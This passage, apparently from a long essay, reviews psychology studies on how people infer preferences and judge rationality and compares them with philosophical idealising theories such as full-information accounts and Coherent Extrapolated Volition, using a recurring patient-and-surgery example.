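In their main experiment, Jern and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates cards showing 47 choices like these. The items were candies for about half of the students and electric shocks to different parts of the body for the rest. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X or, for shocks, could tolerate it. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking for candies and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Jern and colleagues did not adjust the model to fit the students' answers.

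A simpler model calculated only how likely the choice would be if X were the person's favourite. For candies, its correlation with the students' ranking was −0.51. It predicted the ranking badly because it did not account for other explanations of the choice, such as there being only one bag to choose from.

The main rival theory is that people rely on surface features of a choice rather than a model of decision-making. They might notice that the chosen bag was the only one with X in it, or that the person turned down many other candies. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and used regression to find the best weights for them. On choices left out of the regression, the average correlation was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks. Inverse decision-making scored 0.98 and 0.90 on the same choices. A form of regression that is less prone to overfitting raised the feature-based scores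 to 0.85 and 0.88, so the two theories did almost equally well for shocks.

For 21 of the 39 students in the final analysis of shocks, a single feature predicted the student's ranking better than inverse decision-making did, though not the same feature for all of them. A judge who relies on a single feature may go wrong when the researcher changes something that feature doesn't reflect. None of the ten features involves probabilities, which the researcher varies in the patient's case.

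A second experiment, with 160 people online, included a case in which two features conflict. Lee chooses a bag with candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each. Rachel chooses a bag with only X over two bags of one candy each. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but he may have wanted A. Earlier feature-based theories didn't specify which feature should count more. Under the inverse model, Rachel's choice is slightly stronger evidence of liking X, and the participants also judged it to be stronger (*p* = 0.010).

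In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants didn't expect other people to maximise utility perfectly. This expectation is realistic, but it means a researcher can't use judges' predictions in place of their judgements of rationality.

### Explaining choices that look like mistakes

The models so far treat mistakes as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allows for false beliefs and for preferences that change as a temptation gets closer. In one example, a woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a donut all along, she could have gone to a branch of the same chain closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whichever food she preferred.

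They explain her behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, in which a benefit after a delay of *d* is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) times as much as the same benefit now. Suppose *k* is 1 and *d* is in days. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, she changes her mind. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change and ends up in the donut shop, while a "sophisticated" agent foresees it and may take a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

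The model infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and discounting at the same time. In one example, the agent eats donuts on two trips and goes to the café on a third. The model still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts. If the observer doesn't know what the agent believes, more explanations are possible. An agent that takes a long route past a closed noodle shop might have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. Stipulating the agent's beliefs rules out this explanation.

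Evans and colleagues showed 120 people the direct route or the detour. The participants knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier trips suggesting that it preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of its behaviour from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation for the direct route was that the donuts had tempted the agent, ahead of a preference for donuts. The highest-rated explanation for the detour was that the agent was avoiding temptation.

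So when people know an agent's beliefs, they are willing to say that it acted against its own preferences. This is useful for the method, because a judge who can put a patient's refusal down to panic need not treat it as a sign of what the patient values. But the participants had already seen evidence of what the agent preferred, and temptation was on the list of explanations they were given, which came from explanations people had written in a pilot study. They also rated explanations rather than rationality. Someone might think that the woman gave in to temptation and that it was still perfectly rational to have a donut.

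Evans and colleagues checked their algorithm against the participants' answers, assuming that people are experts at inferring preferences in familiar situations. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If people are too quick to see other people's pleasures as temptations, an algorithm that matches their answers will have the same bias.

People also look for beliefs that explain what someone does. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), 41 people watched an animated player search boxes for keys. They knew the player's goal and ranked three statements about its beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. If the player walks to box 1, it seems more natural to say that it thinks the key is in box 1 than to say that it believes box 2 is empty, even if the latter is almost certainly true.

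Ying and colleagues measured how much each belief caused the player's actions, roughly by asking whether the player would have acted the same way with the belief and differently without it. This measure alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the average human ranking. The probability that the statement was true had a correlation of only 0.36, partly because the researchers chose statements that were all plausible. Combining truth with how informative the statement was gave a correlation of 0.68.

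Ying and colleagues did not stipulate the player's beliefs, but their results suggest another way judges could depart from a scenario. If the patient refuses an operation that she thinks has a 99% chance of success, a judge may look for a belief that would explain it, such as a suspicion that the surgeon is hiding something. The judge might then call the refusal rational because of a belief the researcher never gave the patient.

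### Asking what someone should do

Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum (2010), in *Learning Structured Preferences*, asked a question much closer to the one the method needs. In one of their scenarios, John chose a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four days on the beach and two on a cruise. The next year, he could have either five days of each or eight on the beach and two on a cruise. The researchers asked participants which option John should take, so participants had to infer what he likes from his first choice and apply it to the second.

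Bergen and colleagues tested whether people would give different advice when the numbers were the same but the goods worked together differently. The study had 480 participants and 11 scenarios, each with 16 sets of quantities. In four scenarios, either good could replace the other, like two brands of cherry soda. In another four, the goods were useful only in a certain proportion, like bicycle frames and wheels. The remaining three, including John's holiday, were in between.

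Participants' judgements partly matched the utility functions that economists use. In all four scenarios with interchangeable goods, the best-fitting function was the standard one for such goods, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.95. In three of the four scenarios with goods that go together, the best-fitting function was also the standard one for those goods. But participants didn't seem to distinguish the scenarios in between from those with interchangeable goods.

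Two simple rules did about as well as the utility functions. For interchangeable goods, the rule of choosing the bundle with more of the preferred good gave correlations from 0.76 to 0.96. For goods that go together, the rule of choosing the bundle closest to the proportions of the first choice gave correlations from 0.70 to 0.94. So people can give sensible advice about another person's choices, but they may not be calculating utilities to do it.

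John's case still differs from the patient's in important ways. Participants learn something about John's values from his first choice, while the patient's values are left open so that the judges can say which ones they would accept. Participants must also pick one option when saying what John should do, even if they think either would be reasonable. In pre-testing, people assumed that larger bundles cost more, so Bergen and colleagues had to state that the prices were the same, and they dropped a scenario in which equal prices made no sense.

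### What laypeople mean by "rational"

Philosophers use "rational" to mean either being coherent or having good reasons, but other people seem to use it in a third way. *Folk standards of sound judgment* (Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues, 2020) compared how people understand "rational" and "reasonable". Participants described both rational and reasonable people as thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but associated rational people more with logic and suppressing emotion, and reasonable people more with honesty, kindness and fairness. They also expected a rational person to search for the best option and a reasonable person to accept one that was good enough.

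These differences affected what participants expected people to do. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept the decision. On average, participants expected reasonable people to share 7% to 20% more than rational people. Grossmann and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two words in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts.

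People who think that a rational person looks for the best option may also think that only one option can be rational. In news articles, phrases about rational decisions were 1.41 times as likely as phrases about reasonable decisions to begin with "the", as in "the rational thing to do". Grossmann and colleagues take "the" to imply that only one course of action is appropriate. Phrases about reasonable decisions were 3.84 times as likely as phrases about rational decisions to begin with "a".

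Suppose a judge thinks the rational choice is the medication when the operation's chance of success is below 80%, and the operation when it is above. The researcher will conclude that every admissible *m* is about 0.80. But the same judge might say that a patient could *reasonably* refuse the operation at 90%. The researcher would then have mistaken the judge's use of the word "rational" for agreement that only one value is acceptable.

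The lay concept of rationality may be narrow in another way. According to *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, people associate rationality with well-defined problems and fixed rules, and with reducing a complicated situation to one kind of value, usually self-interest. The patient's case is a well-defined problem because the odds are stated. A judge who considered nothing but the patient's survival would say that only the medication was rational at every chance of success below 100%. The researcher would then put *m* at the top of the scale.

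Using "reasonably" instead might avoid this, but it could lead judges to consider other people's interests. A judge might say that a mother of young children could not reasonably risk an operation, however much she hated being ill. That judgement would be about what she owes her children as well as about the illness. The researcher could try both words with different groups of judges and see how much the range for *m* changes.

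These studies also bear on whether laypeople think desires can be irrational. The participants expected rational people to share less than reasonable people, so they seem to have had some idea of what a rational person wants, not just how she pursues it. If a rational person is someone who maximises her preferences, whatever they are, judges should accept any *m*, because a generous person maximises hers by giving money away.

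### Desires that people think others cannot form

Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, provide more direct evidence about desires. They ask when people think someone is free to believe, want or intend something. In one example, a person in extreme poverty sells a kidney for a large sum. Some people would say the seller was free to refuse, while others would say that someone with only one good option has no real choice.

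Their theory is that people think of reasoning as a process we can start but can't override. Once started, it produces whatever beliefs, desires and intentions are rational given the reasons the person has in mind. A person can therefore easily adopt a belief she has good evidence for, but can't reason her way into one she knows the evidence is against. She can still be irrational by not thinking about the question, or by forgetting or suppressing some of her reasons.

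Cusimano and colleagues tested this theory in six studies and report that all six supported it. The first study was about beliefs. In the second, which was about desires, participants thought that people could easily come to want something they had reason to consider good. They did not think people could come to want something they knew would be bad for them, unless they had a way to change how good it seemed. The third and fourth studies tested whether people attribute these limits to reasoning in particular. The last two extended the theory to intentions and actions, including cases of coercion and manipulation.

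The results suggest that ordinary people don't share Hume's view that reason has no authority over desires. In the paper's account, a belief is rational if evidence and logic support it, and a desire is rational if the person has reason to think that what she wants is good. The paper also argues that people apply these standards from the other person's point of view, using her reasons rather than the observer's. Judges need to do the same when a researcher stipulates the patient's beliefs.

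However, participants judged whether someone was *able* to form a desire, not whether the desire was rational. People may think that nobody could talk herself into wanting to stay ill, but not think that a patient who already wants to stay ill is irrational.

The word "could" may cause a related problem. Cusimano and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which a captain can save his ship in a storm only by throwing something overboard. People tend to say that he could not have done otherwise if he throws out cargo, but that he could have if he throws out a person. A judge who reads that the patient "could rationally" refuse might likewise think about how free she was to refuse. If her family was pressing her to have the operation, the judge might say that she couldn't refuse, and the researcher would learn nothing about *m*. It may be safer to ask whether refusing would make sense for her,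 given what she believes.

### How far judges agree

A model that matches people's average answer can be a poor guide to what each person thinks. Jern and colleagues report that each student's ranking correlated with the average ranking at a mean of 0.90 for candies and 0.76 for shocks. Any two students will typically agree less closely than this. If each student's ranking was a noisy version of a shared one, the correlation between two students would be roughly the square of these figures, about 0.8 for candies and a little under 0.6 for shocks.

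*Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) appears to be an earlier report of the same experiments. The researchers sorted the students into groups with similar rankings. For candies, 33 of the 41 students were in one group, and the next largest group had three. But they had already excluded two students from the candy condition and three from the shock condition because their rankings were unusually far from the average. Such exclusions can remove careless answers, but they also remove some of the strongest disagreement.

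These students agreed fairly well about how to infer preferences from choices. Grossmann and colleagues found much less agreement about what a rational person would do in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Of 387 participants, 197 expected a rational person to defect and 190 expected her to cooperate, so two participants picked at random would agree about half the time. When asked about a reasonable person, 303 expected cooperation and 84 expected defection, so two random participants would agree about 66% of the time.

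This result seems to count against Armstrong's claim, but it has several possible explanations. Some participants may have thought that a rational person would care about the other player. Others may have thought that she would expect a similar player to make the same choice as her, which is close to the reasoning for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone may even have agreed that a rational person could make either choice, and picked one because they had to. A researcher should ask judges about each option separately to distinguish this last possibility from real disagreement.

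Armstrong's examples are also easy to judge. Suppose that judges differ about the highest admissible *m*, and that their answers are spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.99. They will all accept the patient's refusal of an operation with an 85% chance of success, and none will accept it at 99.5%. At 94.5%, they will be evenly split. A researcher who asked only about the first two cases would report perfect agreement. A study would be more informative if it asked mostly about probabilities in the range where judges' answers change, and reported the share of judges who accept each option at each probability.

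Judges on a panel may agree about someone's motives and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake about what other people value. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, participants took turns choosing how to split payoffs with another person and predicting how others would choose. They correctly predicted that people would care mostly about their own payoffs. But at the start they also expected envy at having less than the other player to be stronger than guilt at having more, and the choices showed the opposite.

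Researchers might also want to use language models as judges, since a model can answer questions about thousands of patients. Horter and colleagues already use one to decide which human comparisons are probably biased. But any mistake a model has learned can appear in all of its answers, so asking it a thousand times is not like asking a thousand people. Researchers would first need to give the model scenarios that people have already judged, and check whether it reproduces both their average answer and their disagreements. They could start with the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues, whose materials and data are public. If the model ranked those choices as the students did, that would show it can infer preferences the way people do, but it might still disagree with people about which choices are rational.

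## Comparison with thought experiments about idealised agents

The judges take the patient's beliefs as the researcher states them, whether or not they are true. Many philosophers instead imagine a version of the patient who knows more and reasons better, and take this idealised agent's wishes to show what the patient really values, or what would be good for her.

### Improved versions of a person

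*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) starts with ordinary changes of mind. A thirsty person stops wanting to drink from a glass when she learns that it contains poison. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard may lose interest after hearing that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases, the later desire seems better than the earlier one, and the new information seems to have improved it.

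Full-information theories apply this to everything a person could learn about her options. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, they hold that what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, both intellectually and in imagination.

Peter Railton described an influential idealised agent in 1986. A traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk because it would remind him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. The second Lonnie would want the first to drink water. Railton changes what Lonnie knows and how well he reasons, but the advice still concerns Lonnie's actual character and circumstances.

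Michael Smith's idealisation also changes the person's desires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has revised her desires to make them more coherent. Smith illustrates the role of advice with a squash player so angry at losing that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of the player could shake hands calmly, but would advise the real player to walk away.

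In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines changing people much more, and changing everyone at once. He proposes that a very powerful AI system should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The system should act where the resulting wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't decided by a simple majority vote.

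Yudkowsky uses the example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve, to show how the wish to be a better person matters. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from what Fred wants in the relevant sense, which covers only the desires that Fred would want the system to take into account.

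Philosophers call the view behind many of these proposals idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable for a person *because* she would have some favourable attitude to it, such as wanting it, after a suitable process of idealisation. An idealising subjectivist thinks that well-informed people's dislike of pain makes it bad for them. Someone who rejects the view could think that pain is bad anyway, and that well-informed people dislike it because they see this. Idealising subjectivism does not specify which parts of the person to change and which to keep.

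### One patient, two answers

Suppose the patient's *m* is 0.80 and she thinks the operation has a 60% chance of success, but the true figure is 95%. She values the operation at 0.60 and the medication at 0.80, so she takes the medication. The judges in the earlier example accepted only the medication when the patient believed the chance was 60%, so they would find her choice rational. Her informed self has the same *m* but compares 0.80 with 0.95, and so would choose the operation.

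The judges say whether her choice makes sense given her beliefs, and her informed self shows which treatment would better serve her values. These assessments are consistent. Her choice is rational, but it leaves her 0.15 worse off on the scale from death to full health.

A researcher who did not know *m* but assumed the patient was rational could infer from her refusal at 60% that *m* is at least 0.60, and from her informed self's choice to take the medication at 95% that *m* is at most 0.95. But a researcher who saw her refuse the medication and wrongly assumed that she knew the true figure would infer that *m* is at least 0.95.

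It therefore makes sense to hold the beliefs fixed while learning the values, and to substitute the true beliefs afterwards. Once the researcher knows that *m* is 0.80, she can recommend the operation whenever its true chance of success is higher than that. Sometimes the judges' range is enough without the patient's own *m*. If the true chance were 99%, every patient the judges accept would do better with the operation. At 95%, she would need the patient's own *m*, because the judges also accept some patients whose *m* is at least that high.

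Replacing the probability is not always enough. A patient's *m* depends on what she expects life with the illness to be like. Suppose she set it at 0.80 because she thought she would have to stop working, but would set it at 0.96 if she knew that she could in fact continue. With both beliefs corrected, the medication is slightly better than the operation (0.96 against 0.95). An adviser who corrected only her belief about the surgeon's success rate would send her for an operation that she would refuse if she also knew she could keep working. The adviser needs to know which of her values depend on which beliefs, and de Font-Reaulx wants researchers to represent this structure.

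The example is also easy because it stipulates *m*. If people's basic values were written down in their brains, we could read them, correct the people's other beliefs and calculate what to do. Idealisation is supposed to help with people whose desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together and partly in conflict. For them, the process has to produce something like *m*, so we can't require it to keep *m* unchanged.

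### The mistaken smoker

An AI assistant might have to deal with de Font-Reaulx's smoker, who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 3 to him and a serious illness would be worth −20. He thinks smoking raises his risk of this illness by 1 percentage point, so he values smoking at 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. If the true increase is 30 points, smoking is worth 3 − 6 = −3 by his own values. For another man, to whom the illness would be worth only −8, smoking would still be worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. Correcting a belief therefore doesn't always reverse a desire, and an assistant could not tell from the medical facts alone whether a man would still value smoking.

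If judges find the first man's smoking rational given what he believes, the assistant should not conclude that he cares little about his health. It still has to decide what to do when he asks for cigarettes.

Yudkowsky discusses a simpler case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does not really help him. Someone who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. All of these would get Fred his diamond, but only the first two let him correct his own mistake. Similarly, telling the smoker about the risk is very different from secretly cancelling his order.

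Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person and his idealised wish by how hard the wish would be to explain to him. Fred would agree at once that he wanted box B, so the distance is short. At a medium distance, he would need a long education before he agreed. At a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily accept, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision. Yudkowsky makes an exception for dangerously powerful helpers. He does not think a genie would be helping Fred if it warned him about a disastrous wish and then granted it anyway.

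If the smoker believes the assistant and loses interest in smoking, his desire no longer conflicts with its corrected form. If he believes the assistant but smokes from craving, his beliefs need no further correction, and the difficulty is whether he values the craving or wishes he could be rid of it. The hard case is the smoker who hears the evidence and rejects it. His informed self would stop, but the assistant can only predict this, and he still has time to change his mind. It seems best for the assistant to keep telling him the truth and otherwise leave the decision to him. Acting on the corrected desire is easier to justify when someone is about to drink poison by mistake and there is no time to explain.

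### Where reflection leads

The presence of poison and rates of success are plain facts, but idealising theories are also about what someone would want after much more learning and thought. What she would want may depend on the order in which she learned things.

Suppose our patient will both join a group of people with the same illness and spend a month free of symptoms on a trial drug. If she joins the group first, she builds a good life around the illness, enjoys the month as a sort of holiday, and ends with an *m* of 0.97. If she takes the drug first, she notices everything she has been missing and ends with an *m* of 0.70. Both versions of her have had the same experiences and know the same facts, but if the true chance of a cure is 95%, the first would take the medication and the second would have the operation. Even small differences might matter. A commenter on Oleg Trott's post *Alignment*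 recalls an old objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, that someone's mood when she hears an argument can affect whether she comes to trust it.

One reply is that people may reach the same conclusions whatever the order, if they reflect for long enough. This may be true, but nobody has shown it. Relying on it is also risky for a person with settled convictions, who could lose something she cares about by deferring to the outcome of long reflection. A person who has no idea what she wants would lose little.

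A better reply is that the theory can tolerate disagreement. The two versions of the patient agree about most operations. Both would accept one with a 98% chance of success and refuse one with a 60% chance. They differ only when the chance is between 70% and 97%. Idealisation then gives a set of values instead of a single *m*, as the judges' answers do, and the patient may have to choose within that range. Another commenter on Trott's post grants that no single best answer exists, but points out that many outcomes would still be far better than the lives people have now.

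Yudkowsky allows for this problem too. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want and "muddle" for contradictions in it, and he says that a young AI system should stop, or consult its programmers, if either is too great. He would also make it easier for our distant, far more advanced future selves to forbid something than to demand it. For example, if they would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them.

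A deeper objection is that the choice of procedure is itself a value judgement. Hypnosis could also change the patient's *m*, but nobody counts that as an improvement. We would also need a reason to give her wishes on a calm day more weight than her wishes on an emotional one. Even full information, which seems the least controversial improvement, would not settle how she should weigh her wish to be well against her fear of dying.

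The patient's own views about reflection may not settle how she should reflect. She may be torn about how to reflect as well as about what to do, and it is not obvious why her opinions about reflection should overrule her other desires. Asking how she would want to reflect if she were already idealised requires us to know which idealised version of her to ask. It is also not enough that she would approve of a procedure after going through it, because a cult could pass that test.

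David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires determine value should idealise them. Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, we could justify idealising desires by full information by saying that information helps people to want what is good. James Griffin, whose view Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, holds that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. But someone who defines the good by idealised desires cannot use this justification, because there is then no independent good for the desires to match.

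Enoch's objection has less force against the judgement method, because a researcher who gives judges comprehension checks is trying to find out what they accept, and a careless answer can misrepresent that. If she claimed that the judges' answers *made* an *m* of 0.80 reasonable, she would face the same difficulty as the idealiser. She still has to choose the judges and define "rationally", so her method also involves value judgements.

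### Advisers with alien concerns

An idealised agent might know so much that her wishes no longer matter to the real person. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that the goals we use to evaluate someone's life must not be completely alien to her own.

Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that full-information theories violate this requirement. Norlin illustrates Rosati's argument with a tactless woman who freely points out her friends' faults. The woman's ideal adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand what this is like for them, and then wants her to be kinder. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Likewise, Norlin suggests, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself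 is obsessed with it.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. We imagine the adviser with a "bird's-eye" point of view that takes in everything we would see and feel in each of our possible lives. But to appreciate a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity from the inside, an adviser would have to be two very different people. Rosati argues that someone who could change that much would have no stable personality from which to prefer either life.

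Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raises a similar problem. Some facts about a life may be available only to someone who lives it, so the ideal agent in Gwern's summary lives all the possible lives. If she remembers each one, her memories change how she experiences the next. For example, a patient who remembers forty healthy years will not experience illness in the same way as one who has always been ill. If she forgets each life before starting another, her judgements at different times may conflict, and it is unclear which should take precedence. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's complaint that the limitations full-information theories remove help to shape our ability to value things.

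Norlin replies that these arguments only work against theories that require complete knowledge. We could instead ask what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, which Rosati might accept. Norlin also thinks Rosati shows only that the ideal adviser is puzzling, not that it is impossible. Rosati also worries that these theories tie a person to her present motives and so leave no room for asking what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu suggests answering this worry by counting the person's ideals among those motives.

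Gwern argues that Sobel demands too much. If the ideal agent may sometimes be wrong, she does not need to have lived every life, and conflicting judgements are less of a problem. Gwern adds that under any moral theory there will be some cases that nobody can decide. A commenter on the essay suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person prefer one life and some prefer another, we could say that neither life is better for her.

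These replies work well for the patient, who would immediately recognise the reasons of a version of herself who knew the surgeon's success rate. The objections apply much more to the distant selves in Yudkowsky's proposal than to a patient with one corrected belief. They hardly apply to the judgement method, because the described agent has ordinary human knowledge and makes ordinary mistakes. However, a judge who has never been ill may be as much a stranger to the patient as her ideal adviser is.

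### Checking the answer

We can find out what the patient would want if she knew the true success rate by telling her the rate and seeing what she chooses. A researcher could predict the choices of a hundred patients, inform them all, and count how many predictions were right. Nobody can test predictions about what a patient would want after a thousand years of reflection, or if she had lived every possible life.

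Trott suggests giving a future language model the goal of doing what a particular person would have wanted, "having considered this carefully for a while". Commenters replied that a model trained only to predict text would produce whatever text usually follows such an instruction. There are no records of what people want after ideal reflection, so the model would be predicting what someone had made up. Training the model on human ratings would not fix this, because the raters don't know the answer either.

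Defenders of idealisation can answer that an approximate guide is still useful. One commenter on Trott's post would apply Yudkowsky's idea with only a moderately superhuman amount of thought, and treats it as a guide rather than an exact definition. We could also test predictions about slightly idealised agents, and trust the predictions less as the idealisation increases. But predicting the effect of a success rate accurately is weak evidence of being able to predict the results of centuries of moral reflection.

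The judges' answers are easier to check than an idealised agent's because the judges are real. The researcher can repeat the question, ask about a different operation, or recruit another panel. These checks test whether she has described the judges' views correctly, not whether those views are right.

### Judges who share a prejudice

Ordinary judges are influenced by their present opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warns that an AI system that follows people's preferences can reflect entrenched discrimination, partly because people adapt to deprivation. He cites Amartya Sen's point that someone with few opportunities and little hope may accept her situation more easily than someone more fortunate.

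Suppose a patient has always been poor and ill, expects nothing better, and has an *m* of 0.98. Judges from the same community may find this reasonable. On her own scale, a safe drug that cured her would be worth 1 − *m*, or 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the patient whose *m* is 0.80. A health service that gave the drug to whoever valued it most would put her last because she had learned to expect so little. Healthy judges may be prejudiced in the other direction. If the illness horrifies them, they may set the highest admissible *m* at 0.85, and so call a woman irrational who has lived well with it for decades.

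Idealising the patient may not help. If she wants little because she falsely thinks that nobody can treat her, learning the truth may change her mind. But Gabriel points out that, on Hume's view, full information and good instrumental reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harming oneself or others. A prejudice that does not depend on a factual mistake can also survive idealisation.

The researcher can reduce the problem by choosing judges with different experiences and reporting their answers separately. She can also let healthy judges talk to people who have the illness before answering. This idealises the judges only slightly, and she can see how it affects their answers.

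A related objection is that the judgement method leaves no room for moral learning, because it gives people no way to discover that they want the wrong things. For example, a panel of landowners in 1800 might have said that no rational landowner could care as much about a labourer's comfort as about his own. An AI system that treated their answer as final would have preserved their outlook indefinitely.

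One remedy is to treat every answer as provisional and ask new panels as opinions change. The researcher could also ask judges whether particular changes of mind make sense. For example, she could describe one patient whose *m* rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after a year of talking to others with the illness, and another whose *m* rose by the same amount under hypnosis. The answers would show which changes the judges regard as learning. Idealising theories need this information, and facts about the illness seem unlikely to supply it. But judges can assess only changes they understand, so they would be little help with a wish that Yudkowsky would call long-distance.

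### Coherent eccentrics

Idealisation could correct bad values if they always contained a hidden inconsistency. Smith hopes for something like this, because he expects fully rational people to converge in what they want. Gabriel lists him among philosophers who think rationality leads to universal ends that largely match the moral law.

Sharon Street argues against this hope in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly. They include a Caligula who wants only to make others suffer as much as possible, a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Many philosophers think these people are making a mistake, whatever they want. Street replies that we tend to imagine them as ordinary people with a strange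 habit. A real Caligula like this would have no sympathy, shame or doubt through which better reasoning could change him, and would be more like an alien than like any cruel person we have met. Once we imagine him fully, she thinks, it is less implausible that he has reason, from his own point of view, to do terrible things.

If Street is right, giving Caligula true beliefs only makes him better at causing suffering. Her argument is less of a problem for idealising actual people, who usually have other desires that conflict with their cruel or foolish ones. Fred's plan to kill Steve conflicts with his wish not to hate anybody, so reflection can give him a reason to drop the plan. A patient whose coherent *m* is 0.995 has no such conflict, and coherence alone gives her no reason to change *m*.

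Judges can reject Caligula and this patient without finding any inconsistency. Street would say that this rejection expresses the judges' own values and does not show that Caligula has made an error by his own. Her argument therefore counts against treating the judges' range as binding on every rational agent.

Judges who reject a patient with an *m* of 0.995 may be imagining an ordinary woman who is secretly terrified of surgery. To test this, a researcher could show a second group of judges a full account of how this patient lives, what she enjoys and why the illness bothers her so little. If the second group accepted her refusal of an operation with a 99% chance of success, then the first group had rejected her partly because they had failed to imagine her.

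### The inner rational agent

Behavioural economists find that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as which dessert a cafeteria puts at the front. Many of them therefore idealise the agent too. They ask what a customer would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and treat that choice as her true preference.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. A customer with perfect attention, knowledge and self-control might still want cake more when it was at the front, since a display can affect her appetite without any error of reasoning.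 There may be no dessert that she prefers regardless of how the desserts are arranged.

This is a serious problem for theories that assume correcting people's mistakes would reveal a stable set of desires. Railton and Smith can reply that they are asking what a person would want for herself after reflection, not claiming that a rational agent already exists inside her. But they still need her reflection to produce reasonably definite advice.

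The agent described in the judgement method is perfectly rational, with stipulated probabilities and a utility function. This causes no problem while she is fictional, but it can when the researcher applies the results to a real patient. Suppose a patient's *m* is 0.80 when her doctor talks about the years she could live with the illness, and 0.90 when the doctor talks about the risk of dying in surgery. She has made no factual mistake in either conversation, and the judges accept both values. Both values favour the operation if its true chance of success is 95%, but they favour different treatments if it is 85%, and there may be no true *m* to decide between them.

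The judges are real people too, so the same criticism applies to them. The procedure for finding the ends of their range assumes that each judge has a fixed boundary and sometimes reports it wrongly. Suppose judges put the highest admissible *m* at 0.97 when the scenario mentions deaths and at 0.91 when it mentions survivors. A researcher who averaged the two would report a boundary of 0.94, which the judges did not give under either description. It would be better to report both figures and treat values between 0.91 and 0.97 as ones the judges accept only under some descriptions.

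## How the elicited values fare on real choices

To find out whether the values are useful to real patients, a researcher has to compare them with real decisions, because asking the judges more questions cannot show this. She can test prediction by seeing whether patients choose as the values imply, and endorsement by telling patients what the values imply for their own case and seeing whether they agree. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the values favour an operation with a 98% chance of success, but a patient panics, refuses it, and regrets this a week later. Her regret is evidence that the values would have been good advice, even though they failed to predict her choice.

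No published study seems to have tested the full method by stipulating an agent's beliefs, deriving values from judges' answers and comparing those values with real decisions. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some comes from patients who valued outcomes for themselves, and most of the rest from students who chose between lotteries.

### Advice from a range of values

Suppose that the judges' answers put *m* between 0.65 and 0.97. An adviser who knows the operation's chance of success can compare it with the medication at both ends of the range:

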